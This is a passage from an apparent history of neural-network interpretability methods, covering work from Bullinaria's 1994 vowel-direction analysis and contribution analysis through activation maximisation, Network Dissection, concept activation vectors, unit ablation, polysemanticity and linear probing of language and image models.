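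The same procedure could also separate the random groups completely, with a B/S of 0.49. Bullinaria ran this test on the training words, according to the 1994 paper. Thomas Cover had proved in 1965 that, in a space of many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate a random division of points if there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. With 300 hidden units the limit was about 600 points, and there were only 511 words. With 30 hidden units the limit would be about 60, and when Bullinaria trained a network of that size, he could no longer find a direction that separated the random groups.

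### How far the directions were from the network's own

Because this network had only one hidden layer and a separate output unit for each phoneme, Bullinaria could get a much better direction from its weights. The weights into an output unit define a direction in activation space. The score along it, adjusted by the unit's threshold, is the sum that the unit computes before squashing it into its output range. For the choice between the two sounds of "i", the relevant direction is the difference between the weights into the two output units. Bullinaria could therefore measure how far each statistical method's direction was from this one.

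| | 300 hidden units | 30 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| B/S from discriminant analysis | 0.83, groups overlap | 0.75, groups overlap |
| B/S after adjusting the direction to separate the groups | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Can a direction separate random groups? | Yes | No |
| Angle between the discriminant direction and the network's own | 113° | 24° |
| Angle between the adjusted direction and the network's own | 63° | 3° |

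Identical directions are 0 degrees apart, and unrelated directions in a space of this size are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so neither method came near the right answer in the large network. The sign of a discriminant direction is arbitrary, but reversing it would only change the angle from 113 degrees to 67. If both directions did run from the short sound to the long one, intervening along the discriminant direction would have had the opposite of the intended effect on the network, as pushing along a perfect probe's weights did in the toy network for "both". But in the small network, the adjusted direction was almost exactly the network's own.

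Directions this far apart can separate the same words because many hidden units differ, on average, between long and short vowels. The outgoing weights of these units vary in size, but a method that gets only activations and labels uses whichever units help predict the labels, regardless of those weights. The more spare units a layer has, the more of them are likely to correlate with vowel length. Bullinaria's evidence comes from one task and two sizes of network, but the same reasoning applies to any layer with many more units than its task requires.

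### Using the outgoing weights

Scores along the output weights were more useful than any of the other methods. Words near the boundary between the two vowel sounds tended to be exceptions like "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours like "hive", and words with two pronunciations like "wind". This led to a prediction about damage. Bullinaria multiplied all the network's weights and thresholds by a factor below 1, which made the hidden units respond less sharply. The words drifted roughly in parallel, so those that started near a boundary crossed it first. Most of the early errors were on rare exception words, which the damaged network pronounced as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of mistake.

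This was a real intervention, and it tested the picture more severely than another plot could have. But like the noise that Sejnowski and Rosenberg added to NETtalk's weights, it did not target any particular feature. Bullinaria acknowledged that projection onto the output weights would be much less simple in a network with more complicated outputs. The projection also covers only the last step of the computation, from the hidden layer to the answer.

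Dennis Sanger had proposed a related remedy in 1989, called contribution analysis. In 1994 Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explained his reasoning. A large weight matters little if the unit behind it is barely active, and a highly active unit matters little if its outgoing weight is small. Sanger therefore multiplied the two:

contribution = (activation of the hidden unit) × (its weight to the output unit) × (+1 if the output should be on, −1 if it should be off).

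A contribution is positive if it pushes the output towards the correct answer and negative if it pushes the output away. In the toy network for "both", the first hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing on any input. Contribution analysis would therefore have shown, without an intervention, that the unit was unused.

Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk. He calculated a contribution for every combination of hidden unit, output unit and input, and looked for principal components in slices of the resulting table. A slice for one output unit shows which hidden units jointly contribute to it, while a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to.

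Shultz and Elman extended this to networks whose inputs also connect directly to the outputs, where hidden activations can show only part of how the network produces its output. In one test, three networks learned to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point lay on. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other. The analysis grouped these mirror images together, although the networks had to give them opposite answers.

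Shultz and Elman thought the networks were using the symmetry of the spirals, but they noticed that their formula hid part of the solution. For a direct connection with weight w, the contribution of x is w · x · (+1) for a point on one spiral and w · (−x) · (−1) for its mirror image on the other, which is the same number. The factors +1 and −1 come from the correct answers, which the network has no access to when it classifies a point. Leaving them out would avoid this problem, but the analysis would no longer show which contributions help and which hinder.

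Contributions can also predict the result of an ablation. If one connection's contribution is larger than the sum of everything the output unit receives, cutting that connection reverses the sign of the sum and probably changes the answer. Bullinaria reports a simple model, from work with Chater, in which the answer for every input depended on at least one such connection when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, but none did when it had more than about 150. So in a large network, cutting any single connection could leave the answers unchanged, and this would show very little about whether that connection normally helps produce them.

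### Whether a described network is a theory

Many of these networks were supposed to help explain how people read or speak, and even better descriptions of them might not have given psychologists what they needed. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that a network is neither a theory of human cognition nor a simulation of one. A network might pronounce words as people do, and even make the same mistakes, without anybody knowing whether the cause was the way it represents spelling or something incidental, like the number of hidden units or the details of the training procedure. According to Berkeley, in *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?*, McCloskey also denied that a network nobody can analyse in detail could even demonstrate a specific theoretical point.

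On this view, a list of what the hidden units respond to is a step towards a theory, but a theory must also explain how those responses produce the behaviour and specify which parts of the explanation are supposed to hold for people. McCloskey did think that networks could help develop such theories.

Seidenberg (1993), who had developed an influential network model of reading with James McClelland, defended the networks in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* by asking for a different kind of theory. As Goldsmith (1998) relates, he borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory systematically accounts for the phenomena in one area, such as reading. An explanatory theory derives them from principles that are not specific to that area. Seidenberg thought connectionism could supply a small set of such principles that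 apply to many tasks.

Bullinaria's network offers some support for this reply. In training, weight changes that serve many words add up, while changes that serve only a few tend to cancel out. This explains why rare exceptions end up close to a boundary and why damage affects them first, without referring to any particular hidden unit. But the same explanation would apply to two networks that computed vowels in different ways, so it does not show the steps by which the trained network pronounces "pint". Psychologists and philosophers were still arguing about the status of the models in the late 1990s. *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* gave a qualified yes, which depended on what one takes the models to represent.

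Turner, Salganicoff and colleagues (1989), in *Receptive Fields for the Determination of Textured Surface Inclination*, had met the same difficulty in vision research. They wrote that training a network often "only pushes the problem back one level", because the receptive and projective fields are then easy to inspect, but someone still has to work out what computation they implement. So they first analysed the task, which was to estimate how steeply a textured surface slants away from the viewer, using the fact that its texture looks finer in the distance. They used the geometry to derive equations for how strongly filters tuned to different degrees of fineness should respond at each place in the image.

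The equations predicted a new kind of receptive field, an excitatory band with inhibitory regions on both sides. One of its axes is the fineness of the texture, not a position in the image, but when plotted it looks like the field of an ordinary edge detector. Turner and colleagues then trained a network on filter responses to 192 textures, each at six slants, and found receptive fields in its hidden layer much like the predicted ones.

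Unlike Elman and Rosenberg, the researchers here had a mathematical reason to expect a particular feature before they looked for it. They also had a conventional program that solved the same problem with the same equations. The program starts with an estimate of the slant, calculates the filter responses that slant would produce, compares them with the actual responses, and adjusts the estimate until the two agree. The network computes the slant from the filter responses in a single pass through two sets of weights, so its algorithm must be different, even though the equations behind the program also describe the network's hidden units.

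## 2009 to 2019: what units and directions respond to in image networks

Sejnowski and Lehky could read a hidden unit's receptive field from its incoming weights because those weights connected it almost directly to the image. In a network with several hidden layers, this works only for the first layer. A third-layer unit's weights connect it to second-layer units, and nobody knows in advance what those units respond to. By the late 2000s, researchers were training such networks on images and needed another way to describe the deeper units.

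*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways to find what a unit responds to. The simpler one is to run many images through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. The researcher has to decide how many to keep and guess what they have in common. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the unit might respond to the dogs or to the grass.

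The other method, activation maximisation, builds an image instead of choosing one. It looks for

x* = arg max h(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where x is the list of pixel values, h(x) is the total input to the unit, and ρ is a fixed overall size. Without a fixed size, one could often raise the activation just by turning up the contrast. The search starts from random pixels. At each step it computes the gradient, which tells how much a small change in each pixel would change h, moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises h, and rescales the image to size ρ. It stops when h no longer rises much. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For a unit in the first layer, h(x) = w · x + b, and the answer is x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the incoming weights. So the method extends the idea of a receptive field to deeper layers.

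This kind of search can get stuck at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues therefore started it nine times from different random pixels, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. Most starts led to roughly the same picture, and each picture mainly activated the unit it was made for. But with patches 20 pixels wide, different starts gave different pictures. The researchers suspected that the method worked only because their images were simple.

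Early pictures of what a unit responds to were hard to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added constraints that made them clearer, and *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a second network, trained to generate images, to produce pictures that look almost real. But using a generator makes it harder to tell which details the unit responds to and which ones the generator tends to draw anyway.

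### A unit for faces

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights on frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, so it needed no labels. The researchers then tested how well a single threshold on each unit's activation separated the 13,026 faces in a set of 37,000 test images from everything else. The best unit classified 81.7 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 64.8 per cent for answering "no face" every time.

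Choosing the best of many units on the same images used to score it favours units that do well by chance. Le and colleagues tested the same network with random weights, a control that Elman had not run. Its best unit scored 67.0 per cent, so luck and architecture together added only about two points. When they removed the training images that contained faces and trained again, the best unit scored 72.5 per cent.

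The face unit looks less impressive when compared with simple template matching. The researchers cut 100,000 random patches from the training images and used each as a template, scoring every test image by its similarity to the patch. The best template reached 74.0 per cent, less than eight points behind the face unit. The best units for cat faces and human bodies scored about 75 and 77 per cent, compared with 67 or 68 for the best templates.

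Both of Erhan's methods confirmed the description. The images that activated the face unit most were faces, and the image generated to activate it also looked like a face. But Le and colleagues did not ablate the unit, so their results don't show whether the network used it for anything.

### Random directions look just as meaningful

Looking at the top images for single units makes sense if units are the natural parts of a layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this assumption. Write φ(x) for a layer's activations on image x. For unit i, they picked the held-out images with the highest values of

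φ(x) · eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the direction along that unit's axis, so the product is just the unit's activation. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and picked the images with the highest φ(x) · v.

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated individual units with those that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. They did this for a network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. For example, the top images for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

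This was a serious problem for anyone who labelled units by their top images. If the top images for a direction that played no special part in training are also coherent, then coherent top images are weak evidence that a unit is special. Bullinaria had encountered the same problem when random groups of words separated just as well as real ones.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that units are special. One can rotate activation space so that every new axis mixes all the old units, and rotate the next layer's weights to match, without changing any output. However, functions like max(0, z) act on each unit separately, which may lead training to line features up with units. The random-direction test could not settle whether units are special, because the researchers judged coherence by eye and looked only at the few images that activated each unit or direction most strongly.

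### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts included colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a map of where it responds.

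For each unit k, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the data. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image and marked every pixel above the threshold. Call the marked pixels M and the pixels labelled with concept c L. The score is the intersection over union,

IoU(k,c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

with both sums taken over the images. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 300, and 40 pixels belong to both. The union is 360 pixels and the score is 40/360, or 0.11.

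A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of 8 per cent is enough to pass when the marked area and the concept are equally large. It is still well above chance, since two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels would score about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

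They compared the automatic labels with human judgement in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units after looking at the images that activated each unit most. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, that 114 of these 194 units responded to objects and the rest to textures, scenes, parts, colours and materials. For the 194 units, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

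Because people had chosen the 194 units by looking at top images, that figure was open to the objection from random directions. Bau and colleagues answered the objection by applying a random rotation to the layer's 256 axes and scoring the new axes exactly as they had scored the units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Each rotated axis was compared with the same 1,197 labels, so trying many labels does not explain the units' advantage.

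The rotation removed no information. When the researchers retrained the later layers of a similar network in the extended study, accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones. Training had therefore aligned units with concepts even though the task did not require it. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy went from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent.

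The extended study also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. Some rotated axes, including one for heads, had highly consistent top images but scored lower than the matching unit over the whole data set, so the top few images made these axes look more consistent than they were.

A unit that responds to something outside the list of concepts scores badly in Network Dissection, even if its behaviour is clear. The method can also describe a unit differently from how a person would. For example, it reported "chequered" where people saw a window detector. The rotation test compared units only with random directions, and a direction chosen to match a concept might fit better than any unit.

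### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) began by using linear probes to choose directions. To find a direction for stripes, they ran photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

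They then measured how the network's output responds to a small step in that direction. Let h(a) be the network's score for "zebra" when the layer's activations are a. The sensitivity of that score to stripes on image x is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(φ(x) + εv) − h(φ(x))] / ε = ∇h(φ(x)) · v.

The derivative S(x) is positive if moving the activations for image x slightly towards "striped" raises the network's zebra score. A whole class's score for a concept is the share of its images for which S(x) is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the class's score for stripes is 0.8.

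A classifier will find some direction even for a meaningless set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. This removed some spurious results, such as a high score for dots in zebras. Among the remaining results, red mattered for classifying fire engines, and the concept "female" mattered for classifying aprons, although the network had not been trained to classify gender.

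They also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. To find out which networks relied on the captions, they tested them on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the concept scores matched this. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew with the proportion of wrong captions, and so did the picture's concept score. When 50 people tried to judge what the networks relied on from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, they were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

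The derivative goes beyond correlation because it measures the effect of a tiny change on the output. But the direction of that change still comes from correlation. The toy network for "both" does not use the property "at least one input is on", yet h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 are both perfect probes for that property. A step along h1 + h2 raises the output and gives a concept score of 1, while a step along h1 − h2 lowers it and gives a score of 0. The repeated training would reveal this problem if different runs found different directions, but not if every run found the same one.

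Kim and colleagues note that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, so moving towards one also moves partly towards the other. Their score also ignores the size of the derivative, and the derivative at one point may not predict the effect of a large change. Even a reliable score for stripes would not show how the network detects them or how it combines them with the other features it uses to recognise a zebra.

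In 2019, Carter and colleagues introduced activation atlases, which map regions instead of directions. They recorded a layer's activations on a million images and flattened them into two dimensions, keeping similar activations close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and used activation maximisation to draw each average. The atlas shows which kinds of image the layer places near one another. However, flattening distorts distances, and an average can misrepresent the items averaged, as Bullinaria had found with words containing the letter "o".

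### What happens when a unit is removed

None of this had shown whether the network needs the units that are easiest to describe. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one output class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over all the others. A unit that averages 3 for its favourite class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall error on test images increased.

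In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity for a class hardly predicted how much damage removing it did, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units, or on building inputs that those units prefer, may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as stripes.

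Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class. Their AlexNet recognised 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

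The two results are compatible. Every class had the same number of test images, so the loss in overall accuracy is the average of the losses in the 365 classes. An average loss of 0.2 points is a total of 73 points across all classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. A highly selective unit matters to few classes, so removing it barely changes the average. Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but they also found that it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

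Each of the 365 classes had only 200 test images, so the worst-hit class would lose some accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment after a random rotation, removing the new axes instead of units. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when units were removed. In this network, then, units differed from random directions in their effects on accuracy as well as in what they responded to.

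Descriptions of units also helped to predict those effects. The researchers trained a classifier to guess a unit's worst-hit class from how well the unit matched each Network Dissection concept. It picked the correct class out of 365 for 39 per cent of the units in two networks it had not seen. This is better evidence than the images that most activate a unit that the descriptions are relevant to how the network classifies images.

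Still, no class depended on one unit alone. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. When the researchers trained the layer with dropout, which switches off random units during training, removing any single unit did much less harm to the class it affected most. As in Bullinaria's large networks, a small effect from removing one unit may only mean that other units can do the same job.

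The effect of removing a unit also depends on how it is removed. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. If removing a bed unit makes a network worse at bedrooms, that is good evidence that the network uses the unit, but it does not show the steps before and after it. Later work on circuits in image networks tried to trace those steps.

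### Units with several meanings

Network Dissection gave each unit only its best label, although the researchers knew that one unit could match several concepts. One of their units responded to both white ellipsoids and jets. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that units in the later layers of an image network tend to respond to a variety of concepts. For one such unit, activation maximisation produced a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever the search started. Erhan and colleagues had been reassured when every start gave the same picture, but in this case it did not show that the unit responded to only one concept.

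*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the term polysemanticity for a unit's response to several unrelated features, and gives it as one of the main reasons to prefer directions to units. One explanation is that a network spreads each feature over several units, so each unit helps represent several features. A network may also represent more features than it has units by using directions that are not at right angles to each other. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find those directions without knowing the concepts in advance.

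Top examples can mislead for units like these, because they may show only one of the meanings. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this clearly in a language model that Google had released in 2018. The researchers fed the model sentences from four collections and looked at the ten from each collection that activated each unit most. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking out or handing over objects. Someone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and missed the others.

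Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples for units, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. So what Szegedy and colleagues had observed by eye held up in a blind test, at least in this model. The units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

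Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to the geometry of the layer. Each collection occupies its own part of activation space, and sentences close together there tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they will have something in common even if the direction represents no concept. In the collection of website questions, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the rest made up 48 per cent of all top examples, but the illusion remained when the researchers excluded those sentences.

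Some directions did keep their meaning. When each unit was paired with each common word, 1.9 per cent of the pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose, in all four collections. Almost no pairs would do this by chance. These patterns came from counting words over the whole range of activation, not from reading the ten sentences that activated a unit most.

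*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting patterns to subtle polysemanticity. That may be true of some units, but it cannot fully explain the patterns, because random directions looked meaningful just as often. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any description on several data sets. They left it to others to look for the same illusion in image networks.

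## 2015 to 2019: training a classifier to read a hidden layer

The patterns that held up best in Bolukbasi's language model came from choosing a property first and checking it against every input, which is also how a probe works. Rosenberg's regression on vowels, Bullinaria's discriminant directions and Kim's concept vectors were all probes or close to it. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers working mostly on language turned probing into a standard method.

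### Two models and two data sets

*Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov, describes the method as follows. A network f turns an input x into an output, and f_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l. The network has already been trained on one data set for its own task, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and its weights stay fixed. A second data set pairs inputs with a property z, such as a word's part of speech. The researcher uses some of these pairs to train a probe g, which predicts z from f_l(x), and scores it on the others, usually by the share it gets right. The score therefore depends on the probe and the labelled inputs as well as on the network.

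A linear probe has a list of weights w_c, one per unit, and a constant b_c for each possible value c of the property. Given the activations h = f_l(x), it assigns the value c the probability

p(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ exp(w_d · h + b_d), summed over all values d.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the N training pairs,

L = −(1/N) · Σₖ log p(zₖ | hₖ).

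An input adds about 0.1 to the sum if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is only 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most. This loss has no local minima where training could get stuck.

The probe is undecided between two values c and d wherever

(w_c − w_d) · h + (b_c − b_d) = 0.

This equation describes a flat cut through activation space, perpendicular to w_c − w_d. The cut is a line in a layer with two units and a plane in a layer with three.

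A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own, so its boundary between classes can bend. In the XOR example, a linear probe can pick out "exactly one input is on" from the activations h1 and h2, but only a nonlinear probe can do so from the raw inputs, because its own hidden layer can compute the features it needs. A high score from a linear probe therefore shows that the property is in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, while a high score from a nonlinear probe may show only that the information is there in some form.

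### One run from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The model has 12 layers of 768 units (all numbers in this example are invented). She collects 10,000 sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", labels each one, and runs them through the model. At every layer she saves the activations for the last word, here "cabinet".

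She trains one linear probe per layer on 8,000 of the openings, uses 1,000 to choose settings such as when to stop training, and tests on the remaining 1,000. By Cover's result, a linear probe on 768 units could separate almost any random labelling of up to about 1,500 openings. She trains on far more than that, so the probe cannot fit whatever labels it is given.

| Layer (invented example) | Probe accuracy on test openings |
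|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 52% |
| 0 (word vectors, before any context) | 55% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 6 | 91% |
| 9 | 93% |
| 12 | 88% |

At layer 0 the activations depend only on "cabinet", so the probe does little better than guessing. By layer 6, the activations at "cabinet" also contain information about "keys". The difference between layers 6 and 9 could be chance, since each score has a standard error of nearly one point. The drop at layer 12 is probably real. The network may either have discarded some of the information or still hold it in a form that a linear boundary separates less well.

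### Grammar and geography in word vectors

Belinkov names two studies from 2015 as perhaps the first that fit this framework. Both probed word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that an algorithm learns for a word from the contexts in which it appears. Köhn's *What's in an Embedding?* (2015) tested six such algorithms on seven languages. His linear probes received one word's vector and predicted the word's part of speech, gender, case, number or tense, its grammatical role in the sentence, or the part of speech of the word it depended on.

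Köhn gave the scores a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit was the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The upper limit was the accuracy of giving each word its own most common label. No probe could do better, because a word like "put" has the same vector in the past tense as in the present. The better vectors came close to the upper limit on all the tasks.

Köhn also proved that a linear probe gives each label a single convex region. Because the scores are linear, if two points both score highest for "noun", so does every point on the straight line between them. If the probe is accurate, most nouns lie in one such region. An earlier study had sorted vectors into 1,000 clusters and assigned each cluster a part of speech, which was right for 81.1 or 85.8 per cent of words, depending on how much context the algorithm used. Köhn's probes reached 94.4 per cent in both cases.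 Bullinaria had found the same weakness in clustering.

*Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) tested whether word vectors contain facts about the world. A logistic regression probe used vectors for 260 countries, trained on news text, to predict hundreds of entries in a public database, from latitude to membership of the World Bank. The probe was tested on countries it had not seen. For yes-or-no facts it was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for always giving the more common answer. For numerical facts, the error was how far a prediction would move a country from its true place in a ranking of all the countries. The average error was 22 per cent of the length of the ranking, compared with 35 per cent for guessing the mean.

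The probe predicted countries' international calling codes well, with an error of 12 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for always guessing the mean. It did slightly worse than the mean on the numeric codes that a standards body assigns to countries, though the two kinds of code look equally arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues explain that calling codes follow geography, with codes that begin with 2 mostly in Africa, while the other codes run roughly in alphabetical order. News text contains many clues to where a country is, so the probe's success is better evidence that the vectors encode location than that they encode calling codes. Similarly, the count of active inputs in the toy network made it possible to guess x1.

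### The length and order of a sentence

In 2016 researchers moved on to whole sentences. Belinkov describes a study by Shi, Padhi and Knight, who trained classifiers on the hidden activations of a neural translation network. Older translation systems had grammar built in, and the study tested what grammar the network had learned without it, and how much. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) proposed testing for meaning with specially constructed sets of sentences. For example, a classifier might have to decide whether the professor is the one helping in a sentence. If the set also includes sentences with the same words but the roles reversed, the classifier can't tell from the words alone.

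In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues asked simpler questions and ran more checks on the answers. They compared two ways of turning a sentence into one vector. The first averages the vectors of its words, which discards their order. The second uses a recurrent autoencoder, which reads the sentence word by word and compresses it. They trained both on a million sentences from Wikipedia, with vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers.

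They then used 150,000 of these sentences to train probes, 25,000 to tune them and 25,000 to test them. The probes were nonlinear, with one hidden layer as wide as the input. In the length task, the probe had to predict which of eight length ranges a sentence fell into. In the content task, it also received a word's vector and had to predict whether the word occurred in the sentence. In the order task, it also received the vectors of two words from the sentence and had to predict which came first.

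| Task | Baseline | Averaged word vectors | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20% | 45–65% | 82–87% (with enough dimensions) |
| Order | 50% | up to 70% | up to 91% |

In the content task, averaged word vectors of 100 or 300 numbers beat the autoencoder by a wide margin. Only their scores on length and order were surprising, since averaging seems to destroy both. Adi and colleagues worked out what produced each of those two scores.

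To test sentence length, they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the probe was not mainly relying on words typical of long sentences. It was probably using the length of the averaged word vector, which tends to shrink as a sentence gets longer. If word vectors point in unrelated directions around zero and have an average squared length of s², the average of n of them has an expected squared length of s²/n. A sentence of 32 words will then have a vector about half as long as a sentence of eight. The choice of probe matters because one flat cut cannot separate short and long sentences if both surround the zero point on all sides, but a nonlinear probe can use the distance from zero.

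For the word-order task, Adi and colleagues also trained a probe on the two word vectors alone. It did only about three points worse than the probe that also had the average, so nearly all of the 70 per cent came from the tendency of some English words to precede others. The autoencoder's score fell much more without the sentence vector. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, the order score for averages dropped to chance, while the autoencoder's stayed almost as high as before. The autoencoder's vectors therefore encoded word order, which the averages hardly did.

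### A probe at every layer of an image network

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear probes to the layers of image networks and trained them to predict the same classes as the networks themselves. They compared the probes to thermometers placed in many spots at once. Their starting point was a puzzle about information. If X is the input, Y one layer and Z the next, then

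I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No layer can add information about the image, yet later layers are better for classifying it.

Alain and Bengio answer that a network puts information into a more convenient form. A photograph of a lion and a printout of the file's bytes contain the same information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion in time to run. The XOR network's hidden layer does this by merging two of the inputs so that a linear probe can pick out "exactly one".

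Their largest experiment used ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its layers have hundreds of thousands of activations, too many for a practical probe. The researchers therefore pooled each channel (a map of one unit's responses across the image) into one number.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels | Share of photographs the probe got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
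| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.94 falling to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.87 falling to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.77 falling to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.41 falling to 0.31 |

The probes' error fell at almost every step, although training directly optimizes only the last layer to make the classes separable. Probes at later layers received more numbers as input, which may explain part of the overall fall. But the error also fell steadily within each group of blocks, where the number of channels stayed the same, so input size cannot explain all of it.

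In a smaller network for handwritten digits, the layers reduced the probe's error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent even before training, when the weights were random. Training then lowered the error at nearly every layer.

Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a fault. They built a network of 128 layers and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes found no useful signal in the skipped half, and Alain and Bengio concluded that the network was not using those layers. However, a low probe score does not always mean disuse. In Huang and Chang's counting network, some activations that scored poorly did affect the answer.

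### Two ways to do nested arithmetic

Most probing studies looked for one property at a time. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, used probes to choose between two complete procedures that a network might be following. They trained recurrent networks with 15 hidden units to read expressions such as ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ) one symbol at a time and give the result.

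One way to solve such an expression is to work recursively, putting the work so far on a stack at each opening bracket, starting again from zero, and combining the result with the top of the stack at each closing bracket. The other is to keep one running total, adding or subtracting each number as soon as it arrives. This cumulative method needs a variable that Hupkes and colleagues call the mode, which records whether the next number is added or subtracted, and a stack of earlier modes to return to when a bracket closes.

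| Symbol just read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
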